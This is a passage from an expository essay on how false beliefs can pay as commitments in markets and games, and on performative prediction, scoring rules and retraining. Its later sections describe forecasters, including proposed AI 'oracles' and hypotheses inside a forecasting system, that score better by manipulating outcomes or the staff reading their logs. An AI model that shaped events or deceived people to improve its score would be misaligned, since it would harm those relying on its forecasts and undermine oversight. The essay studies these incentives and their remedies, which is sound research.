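Now suppose the first firm is certain that each unit of output lowers the price by only 1/2, and learns the rest of the demand curve from the prices it sees. Because it thinks extra output does little harm to the price, it produces more. Its rival knows the true curve and cuts back. They settle when the first firm produces 1/2 and the rival 1/4, and by then the first firm has come to believe:

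Price = 0.625 − 0.5 × (q₁ + q₂)

At a total output of 0.75, the false model predicts a price of 0.25, which is exactly right. The firm that uses it earns 0.125 and its rival earns 0.0625.

The error would show up only if output changed. If the first firm cut its output to 3/8 while its rival stayed at 1/4, it would earn 0.141, but its model predicts only 0.117, so it doesn't cut its output. A firm that knew the truth would make the cut. Its rival would respond by producing more, and after a few more rounds both would be back at 1/3.

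Economists call an output of 1/2 the Stackelberg quantity, the amount a firm would choose if it moved first and its rival then responded. He and Libgober prove that a firm facing a rival with correct beliefs earns more the closer its output is to this quantity.

| Slope the firm believes in | Its output | Its earnings | Correct rival's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.094 | 0.141 |
| 1 (true) | 0.33 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
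| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.120 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.111 | 0.028 |

The firm loses money if its error is in the wrong direction, and it forgoes the gain if the error is too large. It also has to rule out the true slope, which is 1. If it considered a range that included 1, it could learn the true slope from its data and would then earn the same as everyone else. Fudenberg and Lanzani studied a different kind of change, in which mutants add candidates to the ones they inherited.

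Two firms that both believe the slope is 1/2 produce 0.4 each and earn only 0.08 each. But a firm with the correct model would earn even less against such a rival, 0.0625. A firm therefore earns more with the false model against either kind of rival, so the false model spreads even though every firm ends up poorer, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

How far this goes depends on how firms learn. Suppose each firm fits its demand curve to one rival. Firms that believe in a slope of 1/2 earn 0.08 against each other, but a firm that believes in 1/3 earns 0.083 against one of them, so it can displace them. Firms that believe in 1/4 can then displace those that believe in 1/3, and so on until the price is close to zero. In He and Libgober's theory, a firm meets many rivals and fits one curve to all of them. Once nearly every firm believes in a slope of 1/2, no newcomer can earn more than 0.08 against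 them, and a newcomer with the correct model earns 0.071.

### Beliefs that work as commitments

Heller and Winter (2020), in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, describe false beliefs like this as commitment devices. They say such a belief benefits an agent only if the agent is bound to act on it and other agents respond to the resulting behaviour.

The belief doesn't have to predict well to be profitable. In the same market, Heller and Winter consider a firm that is convinced its rival will produce nothing. The firm therefore produces 1/2, and a rival with correct beliefs again cuts its output to 1/4. The firm expects a price of 0.5 and gets 0.25, so it forecasts far worse than the firm with the wrong slope, but it earns the same profit of 0.125.

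It is harder to explain why a firm would keep believing something that its sales contradict every day. Heller and Winter suggest that people can bind themselves to a belief by avoiding sources that would correct it, following an ideology or religion, or having a personality trait such as narcissism. These also help others see what the person believes. A false belief that fits the data, such as the wrong slope, is easier to keep without such help.

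Shared errors can also make everyone richer. Berman and Heller (2020), in *Naive Analytics Equilibrium*, study two firms that compete by setting prices for similar products. Each firm's average sales are:

Sales = 20 − own price + 0.8 × rival's price

The firms hire analysts to estimate how strongly customers react to price. A careless analyst might base the estimate on past discounts without noticing that staff offer them mostly on slow days. The discounts then seem to attract fewer customers than they do, so the firm underestimates the reaction and charges too much. Its rival raises its own price in response, which sends some customers back to the firm.

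| Estimates | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 277 | 277 |
| Only the first too low | 287 | 351 |
| Both too low | 375 | 375 |

The low estimate here is 60% of the true figure. In the quantity example, a firm profits from an error that makes it more aggressive, because its rival responds by producing less. When firms set prices, a rival responds to a price rise by raising its own price, so the profitable error makes a firm less aggressive and helps both firms.

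In the middle row, the firm without the error gains more than the firm with it. The error still spreads if firms replace analysts when their own profits are low, as Berman and Heller assume. But a manager who copied the more profitable firm in her market would copy the one without the error.

Berman and Heller cite studies in which firms' prices suggest that the firms underestimate customers' reactions, as the theory predicts. Careless analysis would produce the same pattern even if the errors gave firms no strategic advantage, so these studies don't show why the errors last.

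### The illusion of control

He and Libgober generalize the market example into a theory of how models compete. A society has two groups, each with its own set of candidate models. Members meet in random pairs, see each other's group, and play a game. Each group's beliefs fit its data as well as its candidate models allow, as in a Berk-Nash equilibrium, but the data come from meetings with both groups. The established group's model is evolutionarily stable against the newcomers' if its holders earn at least as much on average as the newcomers while newcomers are rare, so accuracy matters only through its effect on payoffs.

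One model does as well as any newcomer's could against correct agents. He and Libgober say it resembles an "illusion of control", because its holders believe that results depend only on their own actions. In the two-firm market, such a firm believes:

Price = (1 − own output) / 2

This is the true price after a correct rival has made its best response. A firm with this belief will produce 1/2 no matter what its rival does, and will earn 0.125 against a correct firm.

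The formula misdescribes demand because it leaves out the rival's output. But it correctly predicts the price if the firm sticks to an output and a rival with a correct model adjusts. The demand curve alone isn't enough to predict that price. A defender of accuracy could therefore argue that the newcomer wins because its model is more accurate about something important.

That accuracy disappears when two such firms meet. Both produce 1/2, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. In this market, the illusion therefore stops spreading when about 18% of firms have it. Firms with and without it then both earn 0.102 on average, compared with 0.111 if every firm were correct. The wrong slope, by contrast, can spread to every firm because a firm that believes in it still cuts its output when its rival produces more.

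### When newcomers have to learn

If the game never changes, a newcomer doesn't need to learn anything about it, because one fixed belief can produce the best commitment. But He and Libgober show that learning can become essential when agents face several possible games and aren't told which one they are in.

The paper gives an example with two equally likely games and three possible actions, where the payoff is the chance of success. In game A, two correct agents both choose the second action, which is also the best commitment. In game B, they both choose the third, but an agent committed to the first would do better. The table shows each kind of newcomer's chance of success against a correct agent.

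| Agent | Game A | Game B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, against another correct agent | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Always takes the first action | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Always takes the second action | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Always takes the third action | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Has an illusion of control and learns | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The learner considers two models, one for each game. Both wrongly imply that the other player's action makes no difference. If the learner starts game A with the model for the other game, it takes the first action, expecting to succeed half the time, but succeeds only 10% of the time. The model for game A predicts exactly 10% for that action, so the learner switches to it and takes the second action from then on. The learner finds out which commitment to make without ever learning how the game works.

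More generally, He and Libgober prove that a learning model of this kind can invade if correct agents earn less than a first mover could in at least one game and the data are clear enough to tell the games apart. They also prove that if the games differ enough, there is a mix of them in which no fixed belief can invade. In the market example, true slopes of 1 and 1.001 are too similar, because a fixed belief in a slope of 1/2 is profitable in both.

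Learning can also change which error is profitable. *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (He and Libgober, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, considers firms that receive private information about demand before choosing their output. Some newcomers overestimate how similar their rival's information is to their own. Among firms with correct beliefs, this error is profitable if the newcomers also have to learn how strongly output affects the price. If they already know that, underestimating the similarity is profitable instead.

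### Success that depends on numbers

A model may fail when few people hold it and succeed when many do. He and Libgober call the extreme case a stability reversal. Their example is a game in which two people each invest 1 or 2. With one choice of numbers that meets their conditions, the payoffs are:

| | Other invests 1 | Other invests 2 |
|---|---|---|
| You invest 1 | 2 | 3 |
| You invest 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

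Payoffs depend on productivity, which equals the total investment. Investing 1 is always better for the individual, so agents with the correct model do that and earn 2 each. A second group wrongly believes that productivity is b times the total investment, minus 6, and learns b from experience.

When this group is rare, its members mostly meet correct agents. In these meetings, the member invests 2, the correct agent invests 1, and productivity is 3. Members can explain this only if b is 3, which makes investment look so rewarding that they keep investing 2. They earn 0.5 against correct agents and 2.5 against each other. Correct agents earn more against both, with 2 against each other and 3 against members of the group.

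When the group is common, its members mostly meet each other. Both invest 2, productivity is 4, and they conclude that b is 2.5. With that lower estimate, they still invest 2 with each other, but they no longer think investing 2 is worthwhile with a correct agent, who will invest only 1. They therefore earn 2.5 in most meetings, while correct agents can earn only 2.

The false model is the same, but its holders learn from different data. He and Libgober prove that two fixed beliefs can't produce such a reversal. A small trial of a model may therefore be a poor guide to how it would do if everyone adopted it.

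### Stopping too soon in the centipede game

In other games, correct and false models can coexist. In the centipede game, two players take turns deciding whether to stop or continue. In one version with ten turns, each decision to continue adds 1 to the total payoff, but if the other player stops on the next turn, the player who continued ends up 2 worse off than if they had stopped.

The player who moves last does best by stopping. The other player, expecting this, should stop one turn earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn. Two correct players therefore stop on the first turn and earn nothing.

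He and Libgober compare them with players who use a cruder kind of reasoning that the economist Philippe Jehiel described in 2005. These players track how often opponents stop overall but assume that the chance is the same on every turn. If opponents stop only on the last of their five turns, a crude reasoner expects a 20% chance of stopping each time and thinks it worth continuing. The table shows each player's average payoff from moving first and moving second.

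| | Against a correct player | Against a crude reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Correct player | 0 | 5.5 |
| Crude reasoner | 3 | 4.5 |

A correct player exploits a crude reasoner by stopping just in time. But crude reasoners do better against correct players than correct players do against each other, so neither group can drive out the other. With g for the amount that continuing adds, ℓ for the loss and K for the number of turns, He and Libgober's formula for the stable share of crude reasoners is:

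1 − ℓ / (g × (K − 2))

Here that is 75%, and both groups earn about 4.1 on average. The formula applies when players continue as often as their beliefs allow. In some other equilibria, crude reasoners stop at once and never discover that continuing would earn them more.

The result also depends on both players gaining when the game continues. In another version, a player gets nothing whenever the opponent stops. Correct players then earn more than crude reasoners whatever the mix of the two, as long as crude reasoners again continue as often as they can.

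### When nothing reacts

These advantages all disappear if the other side stops responding. Suppose the rival in the two-firm market always produces 1/4. A correct firm would produce 3/8 and earn 0.141, while a firm that believes in a slope of 1/2 would still produce 1/2 and earn 0.125.

In the earlier version of their paper, He and Libgober prove that in problems with a single decision-maker, agents whose candidates include the truth do at least as well in the long run as anyone else. This may not hold when the data leave the results of untried actions uncertain, as they did for the shopkeeper who had charged only $10.

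He and Libgober connect this to an old argument that markets drive out traders with false beliefs. Lawrence Blume and David Easley found that markets do this when they work efficiently and each trader takes prices as given. A firm with one rival differs from such a trader because its output changes what the rival does.

### Whether rivals can tell

A rival also has to know, or learn, whom it is facing. If firms with the correct model can't recognise the few that believe the slope is 1/2, they go on producing 1/3 against everyone. A firm with the false slope then produces 4/9 and earns 0.099, less than the 0.111 it would earn with the correct model. He and Libgober show that in a single game, if agents never know which group they are facing but correctly understand how others behave on average, those with a false model can't earn more than those with the correct one. This is because everyone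 faces the same mixture of opponents, and agents with the correct model choose the best response to it.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) found a similar divide in *Evolution of Preferences*, where they studied which preferences evolution favours. A stable outcome has to be a Nash equilibrium if players can't observe each other's preferences, and efficient if they can. This is relevant to beliefs because a fixed false belief affects behaviour in the same way as an unusual preference.

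Efficiency is compatible with the market example, even though the false slope there leaves every firm worse off. Suppose some newcomers produce 0.4 against firms with that slope, but only 1/4 against each other. They earn 0.08 against the established firms, the same as those firms earn, and 0.125 against each other, so they can spread. Recognition can therefore support cooperation as well as aggression, if evolution can produce types that use it this way.

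Real competitors usually have some knowledge of each other, but not complete knowledge. Even rare recognition can be enough to put the correct firms at a disadvantage. If a rival recognises a committed firm only 10% of the time, the firm can still gain by producing slightly more than 1/3, because a small change in output barely reduces its profit when the rival doesn't notice. The gain is only about 0.07% at an output of 0.342.

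This works only if the evidence is conclusive when it arrives. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that when signals about the opponent are almost uninformative, strict Nash equilibria (those in which any player who alone changed action would do worse) are stable however often the signals arrive. When newcomers are rare, a rival that receives a weak signal is still almost certain that it faces an ordinary firm, so it has no reason to back down.

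Recognition also gives other firms a reason to imitate those with the false belief. A firm that knows the true slope but could pass for one that believes the false slope would face a rival producing only 1/4. It could then produce 3/8 and earn 0.141, more than the 0.125 earned by a firm that actually holds the false belief. If many firms did this, rivals would have less reason to cut output when facing any of them.

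### Committing without believing

An agent that knows the truth might be able to make the same commitment. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021), people make it by misleading their own software. Two firms each use a program that adjusts output to maximize profit, given the costs its owner reports. The demand curve is the same as before, but each unit costs 1/2 to make.

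| What the owners report | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both report the true cost, 1/2 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| The first reports 3/8, the second 1/2 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Both report 2/5 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

The owner who reports a false cost knows the real one. Her program produces too much because it has the wrong figure, and the other program responds by producing less. When both owners choose their reports strategically, they end up in the bottom row, worse off than if both had told the truth. (If both firms had no costs, this trick wouldn't work, because the programs don't accept negative costs. An owner would have to misreport something else, such as the slope.)

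The extra money comes from the commitment, which a contract or a program can sometimes provide without a false belief. If the rival only adapts to past output, a patient firm that knows the demand curve could also keep producing 1/2 until the rival cuts its output.

Once the rival has cut its output to 1/4, though, a firm with the correct model would be tempted to produce 3/8, which would earn it more for the moment. If the rival expects the firm to do this, the rival may never cut its output. A firm with the false slope doesn't see that producing 3/8 would earn it more, so it can keep its commitment more easily. This gives the false model an advantage when contracts are costly or when rivals can't check them.

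But the false model also affects the firm's other decisions. Suppose the rival offers to leave the market in return for 0.08 a period. The firm with the false slope now earns 0.125 and expects to earn 0.195 without competition, so it values the rival's departure at only 0.070 and refuses. With the true demand curve, it would know it could earn 0.25 alone, and would accept. An owner who had given the false slope only to her software would still know the true curve, and could take the offer.

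## When a prediction changes what it predicts

The false belief in the two-firm market changed what the rival did but not the demand curve. Some forecasts, however, change what they predict. If a trusted newspaper warns of a likely run on a bank, its readers may rush to withdraw their savings and so cause the run. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. Traffic forecasts are another example, since they change which roads drivers take.

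The true probability here depends on the forecast, unlike in the earlier accuracy formulas. Let f(q) be the true chance of the event after the forecaster announces a probability of q. Nobody can tell how accurate a forecast is without knowing how people will respond to it. A forecast is exactly right when f(q) = q, and two very different values of q can both satisfy this.

Suppose most depositors stay calm if the announced chance of a run is below 50%, and the true chance is then 0.3. If the announced chance is 50% or more, they panic, and the true chance is 0.99. A forecaster who announces 0.3 is exactly right, and so is one who announces 0.99. The expected Brier score still separates them:

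Expected Brier score = (q − f(q))² + f(q) × (1 − f(q))

Announcing 0.3: 0 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21

Announcing 0.99: 0 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099

Lower is better, so the forecast that ruins the bank gets the better score. It also does better under the log score, where the average penalty is 0.06 for the disaster and 0.61 for the calmer week. In ordinary forecasting, the second term cancels out of any comparison. Here the forecaster controls it, and a near-certain disaster is easier to predict than an uncertain week.

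The first term is zero for both forecasts, so it gives no reason to prefer either, even if it is the only term that measures error, as a defender of accuracy could argue. The depositors, however, have an obvious reason to prefer 0.3.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) raise this problem for medicine in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. Suppose doctors withhold a treatment from patients whom a model predicts are unlikely to survive. If those patients die for lack of the treatment, the model's predictions will match the hospital's records.

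### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Sometimes no forecast is right, because announcing it changes the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing if the announced chance of a Covid-19 wave is above 50%, which prevents the wave. Otherwise the government does nothing and the wave is certain to come. A forecaster who corrects each forecast to match the last result will alternate between 0% and 100% forever.

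In this example, announcing 0.5 gets the best Brier score, a penalty of 0.25. Any higher forecast prevents the wave, any lower one lets it happen, and in both cases the penalty is larger. So the forecaster scores best by expressing complete uncertainty about something they could have worked out in advance.

People often make predictions to prevent what they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of estimating a person's risk of a disease in order to prevent it. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 60% risk, the warnings lead them to change their habits, and only 20 fall ill. The forecasts were far too high, but they helped prevent illness, as the model's users wanted.

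### Beliefs chosen for their effects

A belief can have such effects even if nobody announces it. In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves published several cases of this kind as a challenge to accuracy-first epistemology. *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (Konek and Levinstein, 2017) describes the cases and defends the accuracy view against them.

In Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. Whatever his degree of belief x that he will succeed, his chance of success is also x. His expected Brier score is x(1 − x), which is zero both when he is certain of success and when he is certain of failure. The two beliefs get the same score, though Bob would surely rather succeed.

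In an example called Promotion, Alice's boss dislikes confident employees. If her degree of belief that she will be promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x. Only a belief of 0.5 matches the chance, and it also has the best expected Brier score. But if she were certain she wouldn't be promoted, she would be sure to get the promotion, so the belief that gives her the best chance is also as inaccurate as a belief can be.

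Imps is the hardest case for the accuracy view. Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out with a chance of 1 − x/2, where x is her degree of belief that there is a child in front of her. She can match her other ten beliefs to those chances. Her total expected Brier score over all eleven beliefs is then:

(1 − x)² + 10 × (x/2) × (1 − x/2)

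If Emily believes what she sees, x is 1 and that belief has no penalty. Whether each of the other ten children comes out is then a coin toss, so her belief about each one has a penalty of 0.25, for a total of 2.5. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, that false belief has the full penalty of 1, but it makes all ten children come out, as she expects, so her other beliefs have no penalty and her total is 1.0.

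The problem remains under the log score. Complete denial would now give her an infinite penalty, but lowering x to 0.05 would still cut her total penalty from 6.9 to 4.2. Konek and Levinstein accept that someone could construct a similar case for any measure of accuracy.

They reply that Emily's beliefs and her act of adopting them need different standards. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If he buys margarine when the list says butter, he has made a mistake in his shopping, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in her notes. Beliefs, like the detective's notes, should fit the world as it is. An act is good if it changes the world in the way the agent wants.

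By this standard, Emily's denial is irrational. Once she has adopted it, she knows that certainty about all eleven children would be more accurate than her own beliefs. She can't switch without changing what the ten children do, but Konek and Levinstein hold that it is irrational to have beliefs that you should regard as less accurate than some alternative. Adopting the denial may still be sensible for someone who cares only about her total accuracy. Building a particle collider might be sensible for the same reason, but nobody thinks that failing to build one is a defect in a person's beliefs.

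They compare Emily to someone who buys his partner socks and then gives her a pill that makes her want them. The gift now matches her desires, but he hasn't found out what she wanted before she took the pill.

Some philosophers disagree. *Counterfactualism Handout* defends a view that conflicts with the norm of believing what is in fact true, and responds to the worry that the view would permit bribes like Emily's.

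Konek and Levinstein's standard does not always single out one belief. It permits every belief in Leap and, by the same reasoning, both 0.3 and 0.99 in the bank run. If Alice's boss were certain to promote her when her belief was below 0.5 and certain not to otherwise, the standard would permit no belief at all. Konek and Levinstein accept this result and attribute it to the situation, since practical choices can also leave a person with no permissible option.

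### Why a good score stops requiring honesty

A forecaster who is paid by score has a reason to choose predictions that change the outcome in ways that raise the score. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study this incentive in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. Their work is partly motivated by a proposal to make powerful AI systems safer by building "oracles" that only make predictions. An oracle could still affect the world through its predictions.

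They count a forecast as honest if it equals the forecaster's own belief after making it, so that q = f(q). Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. If f has no sudden jumps, there is always at least one. But an honest forecast usually doesn't get the best score. For the Brier score, setting the slope of the expected penalty to zero shows that the best report, unless it is 0 or 1, satisfies:

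q − f(q) = f′(q) × (q − 0.5)

The left side is the error in the report. On the right, f′(q) is the forecaster's influence, meaning how much the true chance moves per unit of change in the report. The error is zero only if the forecaster has no influence at that point or the report is 0.5. Otherwise, a forecaster whose reports tend to be self-fulfilling gains by exaggerating.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when a forecast affects the outcome, every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only an honest forecast gets the best expected score in ordinary forecasting) can give a dishonest forecast the best expected score, even when there is only one honest forecast. They also show that if the forecast's influence varies smoothly and is drawn at random, then under mild conditions a best-scoring forecast with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never honest.

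Their own version of the bank run has a smooth response:

f(q) = q − 1.5 × (q − 0.1) × (q − 0.6) × (q − 0.9)

| Announced chance of a run | True chance afterwards | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.090 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.240 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

The three honest forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A forecaster gets the best score by announcing that a run is certain. That forecast overstates the probability by more than five percentage points, and it makes a run more likely than any honest forecast would.

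To see how large such errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random situations, each with five possible outcomes. On average, the best-scoring report was a distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities (the square root of the summed squared gaps). The forecast often had a lot of influence in these artificial cases, so this average is weak evidence of how far real forecasters' reports would be from the true probabilities.

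### What retraining converges to

Most companies don't calculate how their predictions will affect people. They train a model on recent data, use it, and train it again when its predictions go wrong. Perdomo and colleagues analyse where this leads. Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that arise once people use the model with those settings. They distinguish two standards:

Performatively stable: θ has the lowest average loss of any settings on the data D(θ) that it produces

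Performatively optimal: θ has the lowest average loss when each candidate is tested on the data that it would itself produce

A stable model stays the same when it is retrained on the data it produces, and in this respect it resembles a belief in a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Finding an optimal model requires taking into account that a different model would have produced different data.

A simplified version of Perdomo and colleagues' coin example shows the difference. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.66 plus a fifth of the amount by which the announced chance exceeds 0.5:

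f(q) = 0.66 + 0.2 × (q − 0.5)

A forecaster who starts by announcing a 0.5 chance of heads sees heads 66% of the time and announces 0.66 next. The chance then rises to 0.692, and later forecasts approach 0.7, where the forecast matches the chance. This stable forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.210. A forecast of about 0.767 has the lowest expected score, 0.207, even though it raises the chance only to 0.713 and so is wrong by more than five percentage points.

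Retraining is sure to converge to a single stable model if the data don't respond too strongly:

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the most the data can shift when the settings change by one unit. The loss must curve upwards by at least γ as the settings change, and its slope can't change faster than β as the settings or the data change. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the coin, γ and β are equal, so retraining works as long as raising the forecast by one point moves the true chance by less than one point. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining may never settle if any of the conditions fails.

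They also prove that stable and optimal models are close together when ε is small compared with γ. But in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that a stable model can be far from optimal, and they identify conditions under which it is practical to search for the optimal one directly.

The gap between the two standards is similar to the one in the two-firm market. When a bank uses a model to decide on loans, applicants may change how they present themselves to get a better rating. Perdomo and colleagues show that in this case the bank's optimal model is its Stackelberg choice, which anticipates how applicants will respond. A bank that only retrains its model keeps reacting to what applicants did last time.

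A later paper, *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024), proves that retraining on data from several past rounds reaches a stable model in a broader class of problems than retraining on only the latest round. For example, suppose an event's true chance falls by 1.1 points for every point added to the forecast, and the stable forecast is 0.5. A forecaster who starts at 0.6 and uses only the latest data moves to 0.39, then to 0.621, getting further from 0.5 each time. A forecaster who averages the last two rounds will settle at 0.5.

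It is still hard to learn about a world that one's own predictions are changing. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider an app that learns from its existing users to make predictions about future ones. In the worst case, the existing users make its predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite, so the app's records look excellent but its forecasts for everyone else fail. Rodemann and colleagues find a basic trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it.

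A lender may not know whether its predictions affect what happens to applicants. As *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) points out, refusing someone a loan may make bankruptcy more likely. If a refused applicant goes bankrupt, ordinary records don't show whether the refusal contributed or the applicant would have gone bankrupt anyway. The paper proposes using interventions to detect the effect. If similar applicants received different predictions and then went bankrupt at different rates, that would be evidence that the predictions affected the outcome.

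### Changing how forecasters are scored

For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues show that some scoring rules can keep the report with the best expected score as close to honest as desired, provided the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But these rules make the stakes very uneven. A human forecaster might have millions of dollars at stake for accuracy near a probability of 2/3, but only a few cents near 1/2. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee this closeness to honesty in general. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) finds a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation of yes-or-no events in a model that includes audits.

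Another approach is to train the forecaster as if its reports had no influence. Each training step improves the forecast while holding the true probabilities fixed, and the world responds only afterwards. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a forecast that this process settles on is honest. The process doesn't reward the forecaster for making the world more predictable, but it doesn't steer towards a good outcome either. In their bank example, the forecast drifts down to 0.1 if it starts slightly below 0.6 and up to 0.9 if it starts slightly above.

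Boeken and colleagues suggest asking for conditional forecasts. In the Covid-19 example, a forecaster can correctly predict that there will be a wave if the government does nothing and no wave if it acts. Announcing the forecast doesn't make either prediction false, because the announcement affects infections only through the government's decision. The approach works only if the stated conditions cover every way the forecast affects the outcome.

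Conditional forecasts, though, give forecasters a new reason to misreport. Suppose one treatment cures 50% of patients and another cures 25%, and a doctor uses whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster leads the doctor to choose the first treatment, whose results are as uncertain as a coin toss, and expects a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who falsely gives the first treatment a 20% cure rate leads the doctor to choose the second, and expects a score of 0.19, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. Half as many patients recover, but the false forecast is never tested because the doctor doesn't use the first treatment, just as the shopkeeper never tested her beliefs about the price she didn't charge.

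Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can't prevent this in general, and offer two remedies. One is to pay the forecaster mainly by results:

Score = payoff from the chosen action + Δ × accuracy score

The accuracy score runs from 0 to 1, and its weight, Δ, must be smaller than the difference in expected payoff between any two actions. If a cure has a payoff of 1, Δ is 0.2 and accuracy is 1 minus the Brier score, the honest forecaster's expected total is 0.65 and the dishonest one's is about 0.41. Massari and Newton's goal also adds payoff and accuracy, but here the weight on accuracy is too small to justify a worse action.

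Their other remedy is to score only the error, leaving out the uncertainty that even a perfect forecaster would face. Whoever pays the forecaster has to estimate this from repeated outcomes. If a share p̂ of n similar cases turn out "yes" after a forecast of q, an unbiased estimate of the squared error is:

(p̂ − q)² − p̂(1 − p̂) / (n − 1)

In the original bank run example, honest forecasts of 0.3 and 0.99 would both score zero on average. The forecaster would no longer gain from a bank run, but would have no reason to avoid one. The forecaster would prefer 0.3 only if the score also accounted for the harm a bank run does.

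### Hypotheses that cause surprises

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argues that Bayesian updating itself can lead a learner to favour manipulation, even if nobody rewards the learner for its score. A hypothesis gains weight when it gave what happened a higher probability than its rivals did. It can therefore gain weight by making its rivals' forecasts worse, even if its own also get worse. Demski compares this to a gene that makes the air harder for everyone to breathe, but affects its carriers slightly less. Natural selection would favour the gene even if the species suffered.

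In his example, people read a forecasting system's diagnostic logs, and each of the system's hypotheses can write to them. Suppose the system predicts traffic jams, which normally happen on 10% of days. An ordinary hypothesis assigns a 10% chance every day. Another hypothesis prints messages that lead the staff to manage the road differently on half the days, in a pattern that only this hypothesis can predict. The chance of a jam becomes 80% on those days and 20% on the rest. The table compares this case with one in which the messages prevent jams, using average daily log loss, where lower is better.

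| Effect of the messages | Ordinary hypothesis | Hypothesis that prints the messages |
|---|---|---|
| None; jams on 10% of days | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Irregular jams | 1.20 | 0.50 |
| Jams on only 1% of days | 0.13 | 0.06 |

On average, irregular jams double the odds in favour of the manipulative hypothesis each day. If that hypothesis starts with 1% of the weight, it will overtake the ordinary one in about a week. The system's forecasts will then be worse than they were before the messages began, with a loss of 0.50 instead of 0.33. Preventing jams would make the forecasts much better, but it would also help the ordinary hypothesis, so the odds would shift by only about 7% a day.

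One commenter objected that hypotheses in probability theory are fixed statements, which can't want anything or print messages. Demski replied that "want" was shorthand for the tendency of hypotheses with these effects to gain weight and so come to dominate the system. A practical system with a rich set of hypotheses may also represent each one as computer code, which can do things besides state probabilities, such as print messages.

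Another commenter blamed the logs, which a better design might leave out. Demski answered that the problem can arise without them. If people use the system's predictions to make complicated decisions, a hypothesis can affect events through those decisions.

Demski's argument still requires some of the hypotheses to be manipulative and the system to have enough influence for them to exploit. He is more cautious about neural networks, because their training gradually adjusts a single set of weights instead of comparing many separate hypotheses. Parts of a large network might compete in a similar way, but he offers this as an analogy, without experimental evidence.
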